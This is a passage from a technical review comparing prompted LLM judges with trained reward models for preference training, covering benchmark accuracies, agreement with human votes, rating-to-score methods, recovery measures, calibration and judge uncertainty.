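Training on preferences does not guarantee a good score. An earlier Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.1%, 11 points below its successor. That model and the one Malik and colleagues trained on the same base both scored lower than all three judges in the table. The researchers also trained many other reward models to see what affected their scores. One public preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped with factual accuracy, and combining the two gave a better average than either alone for every base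 model. The base model mattered more than the data on mathematics. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat some Llama-based models ten times their size.

This ranking favors the judges in one respect, because Malik and colleagues tried each general model in two ways, asking it either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one separately, and reported the better result. The ranking also doesn't show how well small judges do, since the published list of top scores contains no general model of around 8 billion parameters that was only prompted. The large judges on the list date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

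Other benchmarks show similar results. In *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of this test, the best reward models that output a score beat the best models that write out a verdict. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long responses, most of the top models are also score-based reward models, though models that write out a verdict do better on the reasoning questions. Lambert concludes in his textbook that models that write out a verdict tend to score lower than existing reward models on such tests, but he co-wrote both *RewardBench* and its successor, so his conclusion is not independent evidence.

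### Agreement with people's votes

Tests that use people's votes as labels produce a different ranking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes came from 6,120 people, the prompts were in more than 121 languages, and the answers came from 20 popular models. The accuracy figures exclude tied votes.

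The best prompted judges picked the voter's choice slightly more often than the best reward model did. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked it 67.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, compared with 66.6% for the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest judge with public weights in the test, reached 65.3% with the better of two prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Athene came within a point of that, at 64.6%, though Llama is almost nine times its size. With this many votes, the sampling error on each figure is less than a point either way.

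The prompt mattered about as much as the type of evaluator. Frick and colleagues used one prompt from the benchmark Arena-Hard and another from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o mini scored 66.5% with the Arena-Hard prompt and 62.8% with the AlpacaEval prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B scored one point higher with the AlpacaEval prompt. A result for "GPT-4o mini as a judge" is therefore a result for that model with one particular prompt.

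The votes are noisy, so even a perfect judge would score well below 100%. No second person voted on the same pairs, so the test can't show how far 68% is below the highest achievable score.

The simple rule of always choosing the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes, more than five of the reward models did, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest in the test. When Frick and colleagues looked only at comparisons in which the shorter answer won, GPT-4o dropped to 52.7%, Llama 3.1 70B to 45.3% and Athene-RM-70B to 55.8%, while Nemotron rose to 62.7%. Any evaluator that gives some weight to length will look worse on votes selected this way, even if the weight is justified. But the drop does mean that judges and reward models tend to miss the same votes.

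The second half of the benchmark uses correctness instead of votes. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, and checked each response automatically. All 32 responses to a prompt came from the same model, so the right and wrong answers are similar in style. Comparing them is closer to what an evaluator does in training than comparing responses from two different models.

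Judges and reward models then chose between one correct and one incorrect response. Athene-RM-70B averaged 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. Claude was more accurate than Athene on the mathematics pairs (86% against 79%) but less accurate on the programming pairs (54% against 68%). With the AlpacaEval prompt, Claude's accuracy in mathematics fell to 63%. So the advantage of general models in mathematics, which also appears in *RewardBench 2*, depends on a suitable prompt and doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning.

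An older experiment by Lee and colleagues compared how well a judge and reward models predicted human choices in three tasks. The judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three Google models they tested, while all the reward models were built on the smallest, PaLM 2 XS.

| Evaluator | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, best zero-shot prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
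| Reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

With two worked examples in its prompt, the judge reached 72.1% accuracy on harmlessness, matching the reward model trained on human labels. Worked examples did not help on the other two tasks. On summaries, the judge's accuracy fell from 77.4% with no examples to 69.8% with eight.

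The summary column probably overstates the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those pairs are presumably easier. They describe no such filter for the reward models' test pairs, so the true gap between the judge's 78.0% and the reward model's 79.3% is probably wider. They also concluded that the judge performs well in absolute terms, citing an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the pairs in this dataset. But that estimate is for the dataset in general. People would surely agree more often on pairs where one of them was very confident, so the judge may have done worse than a second person would have.

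The other two columns are unfiltered, so they allow a fairer comparison, although the samples of pairs still differed between the judge and the reward models. Training on human labels added about 7 points on helpfulness and between 0 and 1.5 points on harmlessness, depending on whether the judge had worked examples. Even the reward model trained on human labels was wrong on more than a quarter of harmlessness pairs, which suggests that the labels were noisy.

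Comparing the two reward models is more informative because they are the same size and were tested on the same pairs. Replacing human training labels with the judge's labels lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on summaries, 8.2 on helpfulness and 2.4 on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues point out that some gap is natural, since the human training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A reward model trained on them can learn those raters' habits, such as a preference for a certain length or tone, and score higher on the test as a result. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 8.2-point gap on helpfulness comes from better judgement and how much from familiarity with the raters.

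The accuracy a reward model loses by training on a judge's labels instead of human ones also depends on the judge's prompt. A plainer prompt gave labels that matched human preferences less often (76.1% against 78.0%), but those labels produced the more accurate of the two summarisation reward models described earlier, only 1.4 points below the one trained on human labels. Perhaps the plainer prompt's errors were more random, so training averaged them out. Either way, a judge's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the accuracy of a reward model trained on its labels.

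### Which scores predict a better policy

Developers mainly use these accuracies to choose an evaluator for training, so it matters whether higher accuracy leads to a better policy. To test this, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reinforcement learning loop. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses from the original Llama model. The top response was used as the chosen one, and a response from a random place in the ranking as the rejected one.

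The researchers then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes. The policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the Arena's scale, where a 44-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. The original model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, though by less than the margin of error. All nine reward models had been popular and high-scoring, so popularity and high scores did not guarantee an improvement.

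Of the measures the researchers tried, accuracy on human votes best predicted the policies' scores. Accuracy on correctness was also useful, especially in mathematics, but less so. Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 Arena models had almost no predictive value. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on individual votes of any evaluator in the test, 56.6%, but its ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model. Averaging over thousands of comparisons hid its many errors on single pairs. DPO learns from single pairs, and the policy trained with this reward model scored 1173.

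Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the policies' scores. This may be partly because the researchers picked reward models that were already near the top of that benchmark. Differences among such high scores may be mostly noise, or may reflect how closely developers had tuned their models to the test.

The headline correlation between benchmark and policy is 0.77, calculated from nine policies. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Even this interval is too narrow, because the researchers compared many measures in many categories, and the best of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate.

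The result also depends heavily on two reward models. In the published scores, overall accuracy on human votes correlates at 0.71 with the Arena scores of the nine policies. The correlation falls to 0.28 without Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which ranked first and second on both measures. Four of the benchmark's authors also helped build the Athene models. The result may still be right, but it would be more convincing if other accurate reward models had also produced better policies. None of the nine evaluators was a prompted judge, so it is an extrapolation to assume that GPT-4o, which was one point more accurate than Athene-RM-70B, would produce a better policy.

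Malik and colleagues had far more data on best-of-N sampling, a simpler use of reward models in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They ran 113 reward models on sets of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. In this setting, the reward model only chooses among responses that a fixed model has already written, which is close to what the benchmark measures.

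Benchmark scores predicted results less reliably in reinforcement learning. In tests of 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, those with low benchmark scores produced weak policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had been built on a different model from the policy, for example on Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama when the policy was Tulu, another descendant of the same Llama base model. Reward models trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also did worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model and data rather than download the finished reward model.

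### What training on preferences adds, and where it fails

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, because the judges and reward models were different models. Mahan and colleagues isolated it in 2024 by using Llama 3.1 8B for every evaluator. They prompted it as a zero-shot judge and trained versions of it in several ways, each on one of two datasets. UltraFeedback has 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and UltraInteract covers multi-step reasoning in mathematics, programming and logic. They tested each evaluator on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on *RewardBench*, which neither dataset was designed to match.

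The prompting method made a large difference to the judge's accuracy. When the judge had to answer immediately, it was right on 52.25% of UltraFeedback pairs, barely above chance, and 60.60% of RewardBench pairs. When it reasoned first and the majority of 32 attempts decided the answer, its accuracy rose to 67.75% and 75.18%, though the paper elsewhere gives the RewardBench figure as 77.8%. By comparison, reasoning first raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' much larger judge on summaries by at most 1.4 points.

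Most of the gain probably came from the reasoning, not the voting. Voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench in the cases that Mahan and colleagues single out. Lee and colleagues found that voting hurt. Their judge scored 78.0% when it always wrote its most likely reasoning, but between 72.8% and 76.2% when they averaged 16 randomly varied attempts. The two findings are compatible because Mahan and colleagues compared 32 random attempts with one random attempt. Voting can recover some of the accuracy lost to randomness without beating a judge that always writes its most likely reasoning.

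The trained evaluators included an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, a model trained to state its verdict immediately, and a model trained to reason first. To train the last, the researchers had it write reasoning about each pair, then used DPO to make reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely and reasoning that led to the wrong one less likely.

| Evaluator (all Llama 3.1 8B) | UltraFeedback, after training on it | RewardBench, after the same training | UltraInteract, after training on it | RewardBench reasoning, after the same training | Rest of RewardBench, after the same training |
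|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge with reasoning (no training) | 67.75% | 75.18% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% | below 78.0% |
| Trained to state a verdict | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% | below 78.0% |
| Trained to reason first | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

All three trained evaluators beat the zero-shot judge on pairs like those they had trained on, by about 6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 21 to 25 on UltraInteract. The paper's abstract says zero-shot judges fall 9% to 36% short of Bradley-Terry models. That range appears to be relative, which makes the gap sound larger than it does in percentage points.

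GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the 6-point gap there shows that a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts predicts GPT-4's further verdicts, including the habits they reflect, better than a model without that training. It is not direct evidence about human preference. Lee and colleagues found a 7-point gap on helpfulness using human labels, which is better evidence that training helps a model predict human preferences.

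RewardBench tests whether the training carries over to new material, and the results depended heavily on the training dataset. After training on the broad instructions of UltraFeedback, the two evaluators that write out a verdict did at least slightly better than the zero-shot judge. After training on the narrower UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry reward model scored 94% on held-out pairs but below 50%, worse than chance, on the reasoning part of RewardBench. It had probably learned features that mark good answers in UltraInteract but bad ones elsewhere. A developer could not have detected this problem from the held-out score alone.

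The evaluator trained to reason first generalized much better. It scored more than 10 points higher than the zero-shot judge on new reasoning problems and only 3 points lower on everything else. But writing out reasons isn't enough by itself. Mahan and colleagues also trained a version on reasoning that the model had written after being told the right answer. Over three rounds of training on UltraInteract, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 85% to 89% and then 91%, while its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 69% to 61% and then 58%. They suspect that reasoning written after the fact differs from what the model would write on its own, so training on it doesn't help the model reason about unfamiliar tasks.

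Trained reward models can do well on new material. The top entry in RewardBench 2 is a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, and about 70% of that benchmark's prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Performance on new material seems to depend on whether the training pairs cover the kinds of prompts and responses that the evaluator will later judge. With thousands of labels on such pairs, training is likely to work better than prompting a model of the same size. If the labels come from only one narrow area, the untrained judge may be the safer choice for everything else. To find out which case applies, a developer needs to test on pairs from outside the training data, ideally the policy's own responses with fresh human labels.

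## How well numeric ratings rank responses

Most of the tests described so far asked an evaluator to choose between two responses. Direct RLAIF instead rates each response separately, and the policy learns from the differences between ratings. A judge can give sensible ratings on average and still fail to distinguish several decent answers to the same question. How often this happens depends on the judge and on how the developer turns its output into a number.

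### From token probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. The simplest way to get a rating is to take the most likely number, but this discards the other probabilities.

In direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues use them. They take the probability the judge gives to each number from 1 to 10, divide each by their total so that they add up to 1, and compute the expected score:

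s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

Suppose a judge gives response A a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so a developer who reads only that number sees a tie. The expected scores are 7.45 for A and 6.55 for B. The last step rescales these scores to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, a score s becomes (s − 5.5) / 4.5, and the rewards are 0.43 for A and 0.23 for B.

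The developer could also sample ratings according to their probabilities and average them. With one sample per response, A and B would tie 30% of the time and A would rank higher otherwise. With five samples per response, they would tie only about once in 400 comparisons. As the number of samples grows, the average approaches the expected score, which can be computed from a single pass through the judge.

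Ranking by expected score can also reverse the order given by the most likely ratings. Suppose the judge gives response C a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3, perhaps because one step may be a serious error, and gives response D a 7 with certainty. C has the higher most likely rating and would beat D in 60% of random draws, but its expected score is 6.0, below D's 7.0. Averaging treats the drop from 8 to 3 as five times as large as the drop from 8 to 7, and people may not see it that way.

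Some models split the number 10 into two tokens, 1 and 0, so a program that reads only the first token would count a 10 as a 1. A response with a probability of 0.7 for a 9 and 0.3 for a 10 should score 9.3, but that program would give it 6.6. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids the problem. Rescaling the ratings' probabilities to sum to 1 can also hide a judge that isn't following its instructions. If the ten ratings hold only 5% of the probability because the model was likely to write a sentence instead, the rescaled figures will look as definite as any others.

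A yes-no question gives a simpler score. The developer asks a question such as "Is this response helpful?" and computes P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, used these scores as rewards for goals such as making text less toxic or film reviews more positive. Yes-no questions suit these properties because a text more or less has or lacks them, but they suit general quality less well. Two good answers to a tax question would both get a confident yes, so their order would depend on how sure the judge is that each one is helpful rather than on how helpful each one is.

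Yes-no scores also bunch up near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by only 0.001, so a policy would gain almost nothing by moving from one to the other. The logarithm of P(yes) / P(no) spreads them out to 6.2 and 6.9 without changing their order. This looks like a Bradley-Terry score, but nobody has fitted it to comparisons, so the gap between two scores doesn't predict how often people will prefer the higher-scoring response. With reward-model scores, a gap of 0.7 predicts that they will prefer it about two thirds of the time.

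### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg ran the most detailed test of how well ratings rank responses, which produced the pooled correlation of 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 mentioned earlier. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses to each. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge gave each response a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Each response also had an existing reference score.

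The four responses to each prompt are fairly similar in quality, as they would be in training. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Given these shares, ranking responses to the same prompt contributes about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't rank responses within a prompt would still have reached 0.41, while perfect ranking would have raised the correlation to only 0.63.

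Landesberg's main measure is recovery, which compares the judge's choice with a random choice and a perfect one:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (quality of the best response − average quality),

with each term averaged over all prompts. Suppose four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that picks the 0.90 has a recovery of 100%, and one that ties all four and picks at random has 0%. Picking the second best gives −27%, because 0.70 is below the average. Recovery therefore depends heavily on finding the one response that stands out.

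In the main test, recovery was 21% (95% interval: 19% to 23%). The judge picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. Landesberg reports that at least two responses shared the top score on 99% of prompts, so the choice between them was random. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. When it gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference on 67.6% of pairs. Counting ties as half right lowers that to 55.2%.

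Landesberg also derives recovery for an idealised case where scores follow a normal distribution and never tie. In that case, a response one standard deviation above average on the judge's scores is, on average, r standard deviations above average on the reference scores, where r is the within-prompt correlation. The judge's choice therefore gains r times as much as the best choice would, so recovery equals r. The predicted recovery for this judge is 27%, a little above the actual 21%.

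Ties probably explain some of the difference. In a simulation that held noise constant, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 possible values, 51.1% with ten and 40.8% with five. This suggests that replacing written ratings on a ten-point scale with expected scores might add around 6 percentage points at most, provided the judge uses the whole scale. A judge that gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8 loses more to ties than the simulation implies, so it could in principle gain more from expected scores.

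Five other judges rated responses to 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

For all five judges, recovery is within about 6 points of the within-prompt correlation, as the idealised case predicts. The two measures don't rank the judges identically, since GPT-4.1 mini has a slightly higher within-prompt correlation than Claude Sonnet 4 but a slightly lower recovery. The pooled correlation puts all five in the right order but overstates each one's recovery by 11 to 23 points. Llama 3.3 70B came last, and most of the responses it rated were its own.

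Including easy comparisons would have inflated these scores. The dataset has a fifth response to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. Adding it raises the main judge's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge is no better at telling the other four apart. Recovery was 87% on 300 prompts from *RewardBench 2*, where three of four responses are wrong, and about 32% on 512 mathematics prompts from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

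### Where the reference scores came from

Landesberg takes the reference scores as given, but an earlier paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), describes what appear to be the same responses, from the same five model configurations to 5,000 Arena prompts. Its reference scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlations in the table therefore measure agreement with GPT-5, not with people, even though the prompts came from Arena users. GPT-5.2's lead may be partly due to its close relation to GPT-5.

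GPT-5 scored each response only once, and its scores vary randomly between runs, so the reference scores are noisy. The noise affects rankings within a prompt more than the pooled correlation, because the real differences between responses to the same prompt are small. It also makes perfect selection look better than it is, because the highest of four noisy scores is high partly by luck. But noise can't be the main reason the within-prompt correlation is only 0.27, because GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 on a sample of the same data.

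The judge's identity is less certain. Landesberg says it was GPT-5, the same version that supplied the reference scores in the earlier paper, run at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. But Landesberg and Narayan say that version did not offer this setting when they ran their experiment. Their own judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model about 16 times cheaper. It would also be odd for GPT-5 to correlate at only 0.47 with its own scores when GPT-5.2 reached 0.87.

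Other results in the newer paper also make it likely that the main scores came from GPT-4.1 nano. In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1 nano had a pooled correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main judge, though its recovery there was only 2%. In a pilot with 40 prompts, GPT-5's ratings recovered 80% of the possible gain. A sample that small could easily be off by 25 points, but hardly by the roughly 60 points that separate this result from the main judge's 21%. If the main judge was GPT-4.1 nano, the 21% is the result for a small, cheap judge and is more relevant to direct RLAIF than it first appears.

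### Ratings or comparisons

If ties are the problem, asking the judge to compare two responses directly might solve it. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Ratings tied on 59.8% of them and direct comparisons on 3.9%. Recovery, measured here for a choice between two responses, rose from 21.1% with ratings to 61.2% with comparisons. On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, the judge picked a response nearly every time when comparing directly, and was right on 78.5%.

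This looks like strong evidence that judges can detect differences their ratings don't show, provided the same model produced the ratings and made the comparisons. The paper says one model did both. If GPT-4.1 nano instead produced the ratings and GPT-5 made the comparisons, the test compared two models as well as two methods, and GPT-5 would have had an advantage in matching reference scores it had written itself. Settling this would require checking the released data.

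A smaller test avoids the problem because each judge used both methods on the same prompts. The judge either rated four responses or compared all six pairs, and the response with the best record won. With GPT-4.1 mini and 100 prompts, ratings recovered 26% of the possible gain and comparisons recovered 12%. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, ratings recovered 80% and comparisons 69%. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that ratings are better, but the results don't support the idea that comparisons triple recovery.

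A third analysis used whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 of the prompts. Recovery was 51% with comparisons and 21% with ratings. Almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and the doubt about the judge applies here too.

It remains unclear how much a small judge loses by rating responses one at a time instead of comparing them, although comparisons produce fewer ties. The question matters less in practice for direct RLAIF, because comparing every new response with several others at each training step would multiply the computation required.

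### Two small judges and nine people

In Tiwari's study, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and nine people rated three GPT-2 answers to each of 100 questions. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.258 for Llama and 0.303 for Qwen. Both are slightly below the Pearson correlations given earlier, so a few extreme ratings don't explain the weak agreement.

Llama's ratings typically differed from the human average by 27.7 points, and Qwen's by 18.6. Much of Llama's error comes from rating answers too high overall. Qwen had less of this bias, so more of its error must come from rating some answers too high and others too low.

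Agreement varied a good deal between types of question.

| Type of question (60 answers each) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

With 60 answers, Fisher's formula gives intervals of 0.40 to 0.73 for Llama's correlation on factual questions and −0.23 to 0.28 for its correlation on mathematics. The true intervals are wider because the answers come in groups of three. Even so, both judges clearly did better on facts than on reasoning or writing, and Qwen's lead in mathematics is too large to be explained by chance. These judges would give a policy trained on many kinds of prompt useful feedback on some kinds and nearly random feedback on others, and the overall correlation of 0.3 describes neither case well.

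Both judges nearly always repeated their scores exactly, so averaging more runs would change almost nothing. Expected scores, which weight each possible rating by its probability, might not help much either if the judges sampled their ratings. Llama gave the same rating in all three runs on 97% of answers, which under sampling implies that one rating nearly always had a probability of about 99%, so the expected score would be close to that rating. If the judges instead always chose the most likely rating, identical runs are no evidence about the other ratings' probabilities, which might still contain useful information.

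Tiwari also checked whether length explains the results, using a partial correlation. This is the correlation that remains after removing the part of each score that length can predict. If h is the human rating, j the judge's rating and l the length, it equals

(r(h,j) − r(h,l) × r(j,l)) / √((1 − r(h,l)²)(1 − r(j,l)²)).

Length explains very little of the models' agreement with people. Controlling for it lowers Llama's agreement from 0.275 to 0.265 and raises Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364. People rated longer answers slightly higher (a correlation of 0.16), Llama did so even more weakly (0.09), and Qwen leaned slightly towards shorter answers (−0.11). But the answers averaged only 130 characters, about a sentence or two, and none was longer than 365. Length bias could still be strong on answers of several paragraphs, where length varies much more.

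Tiwari pools the correlations across questions and reports none within individual questions. The three answers to each question came from one weak model, so they may differ only slightly, and the judges may have ranked them even less accurately than the correlation of 0.3 suggests. Both judges are from 2024, and newer models of the same size may do better.

### Calibration and rubrics

A judge that rates every response 23 points too high seems easy to correct. One can collect reference scores for a small sample of responses and use them to estimate the average reference score for each rating. A common method is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve in which a higher rating never maps to a lower estimate.

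Calibrating a judge's scores works well for estimating averages. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1 nano to estimate the average quality of each model configuration in their dataset, treating GPT-5's average score as the true value. With raw scores, their 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of the experiment. Calibration reduced the typical error by 72%, and about 95% of intervals contained the true value when the interval method also allowed for uncertainty in the calibration.

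Raw scores put about 91% of pairs of configurations in the right order, and calibration with response length as an extra input raised this to 94%. Averaging over many prompts hides most of the judge's errors, as with the Skywork reward model, which ranked 20 models well but did badly on single pairs of responses.

Calibration doesn't help a judge choose between responses to one prompt, because a curve that never goes down can't reverse the order of two scores. At most, it can create new ties by merging neighbouring scores. Landesberg calibrated all five judges in the earlier table this way. Their pooled correlations rose by 23% on average, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

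Adding response length to the calibration can change how responses rank, since two responses with the same rating can then get different estimates. Adding it raised recovery by 2.6 points on average but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, often in the wrong direction.

A curve can affect rankings in one case, when a developer who uses expected scores calibrates each number on the scale before averaging. In the earlier example, response C had a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3, and D was certain to get a 7. If answers rated 3, 7 and 8 are worth 5, 6 and 8 to people, C scores 6.8 and D scores 6.0, which reverses the original order. Neither paper tested this.

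Calibration also depends on the responses used to learn it. Landesberg and Narayan learned a calibration on one configuration and applied it to the others. It worked for three, but overestimated the deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065. In reinforcement learning, the policy's responses keep changing, so a calibration learned at the start of training may be inaccurate by the end.

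A more detailed rubric, meaning written criteria for the judge to apply, can change the ratings themselves, but the evidence that it improves agreement with people is mixed. Lee and colleagues compared a short instruction with one resembling the guidelines that human raters usually get. Without worked examples or written reasoning, the longer version raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but lowered it from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness. When the judge also reasoned first, the longer version lowered agreement on helpfulness by 1.3 points. They suggest that summarisation benefits more from instructions because it is the more complex task. In all of these tests the judge compared responses rather than rating them, so the effect on ratings may differ.

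Tiwari's judges had a fairly detailed rubric, with five criteria and a description of each 20-point band of the scale, but Llama was still far too lenient. Since both judges used the same rubric throughout, the study can't show whether a shorter one would have been worse.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend rubrics that score several qualities separately, because a coarser version of a judge's scores can never contain more information than the original. Separate scores do create a finer scale: five qualities rated from 1 to 5 can add up to 21 different totals, while a single rating has only five values. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish the qualities. If it gives each response the same score on all five, the total contains no more information than a single rating would.

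Asking the judge to reason before rating may not help either. On 300 of Landesberg's prompts, step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of correct choices from 39% to 35%, though the drop may be due to chance. Mahan and colleagues found large gains from reasoning, but their judge compared responses instead of rating them individually.

### Measures of the judge's uncertainty

A judge's output can also indicate how much to trust its rating. The obvious measure is the probability the judge assigns to the rating token it writes, and expected scores rely on these probabilities being informative.

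Landesberg tested two ways of getting a judge's confidence on 490 pairs of responses. In the first, the judge answered A or B, and the probabilities of those two tokens gave its confidence. In the second, the judge wrote the probability that A was better. When the token probability for A was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of those cases. When the written probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76% of those cases. Across all levels of confidence, the typical error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones.

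If judges are also overconfident when rating from 1 to 10, they will put nearly all the probability on one number, and expected scores will barely differ from written ones. Those very small differences would still break ties, and could do so correctly, because overconfident probabilities can be in the right order. Testing this would take another experiment, since Landesberg's judges wrote whole numbers.

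On 500 prompts, averaging five ratings for each response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. The share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the ties were broken little better than at random. Rating each response once, then rating only the top two again when their scores were close, gave 51.0% correct choices with fewer than eight ratings per prompt instead of 20.

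The spread of the five ratings and the width of a 95% interval that the judge wrote next to its rating both correlated at 0.26 with how much a perfect choice would have improved on the judge's choice. The gap between the top two scores, which many developers would use as a measure of confidence, correlated at 0.01, largely because it was nearly always zero. Landesberg replaced the judge's choice with the reference's on the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals, which captured 26% of the improvement that an ideal selection of prompts would have brought. Selecting prompts by the gap captured 5%.

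The written intervals were too narrow and contained the reference score only 74% of the time. A team can use them to decide which ratings to check first, but not to estimate how large the errors are.

### The missing comparison with a reward model

No published study seems to have correlated a small prompted model's ratings from 1 to 10 with a trained reward model's scores on the same responses. This is surprising, since direct RLAIF replaces the reward model's scores with such ratings. The closest evidence is Landesberg's test of cheap judges against GPT-5.2, in which the within-prompt correlation was 0.54 for GPT-5 mini and 0.29 for GPT-4.1 nano. But GPT-5.2 is also a prompted judge, and may share tendencies with smaller OpenAI models that a reward model trained on human choices would lack.

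A study to fill the gap would not be expensive. It could use 500 prompts like those in training, with four responses to each. All the responses should come from the policy the developer intends to train, because mixing responses from several models would make the task easier than it is in training. The judge could be the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and the reward model could be one trained from that same model, such as Skywork-Reward-V2. Differences between the two would then come mostly from preference training rather than model size or family.

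The judge would rate each response once, and the researchers would save the probabilities of all ten numbers. That run would give both the written rating and the expected score, and a second run with a yes-no question would add a third measure. The main result should be the within-prompt correlation, because reward-model scores are comparable only within a prompt. With 2,000 responses to 500 prompts, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have an interval from about 0.25 to 0.35. The study should also report ties, length-controlled correlations, and the recovery for each kind of rating with the reward model's scores as the reference.

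Human labels are still needed to tell which evaluator is right when the two disagree, and they are most useful on those pairs. In the earlier example of a reward model and a slightly less accurate judge, the reward model was right on about 56% of disputed pairs. Detecting an advantage that small with 80% power takes roughly 500 disputed pairs, one from each prompt. If people sided with the judge about as often as with the reward model, a low correlation between the two evaluators would not be a reason to reject the judge.

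## How agreement changes with model size and task

Small judges usually agree with people less often than large ones do. A low score may mean that the judge doesn't recognise the better response, that its verdict depends on the order of the responses, or that the pairs are so close that people would disagree about them too. A developer can reduce the effect of order without a larger model, but no model can do much about pairs on which people are split. The best way to separate these causes is to test several model sizes on the same pairs with the same prompt.

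### Three sizes of PaLM 2

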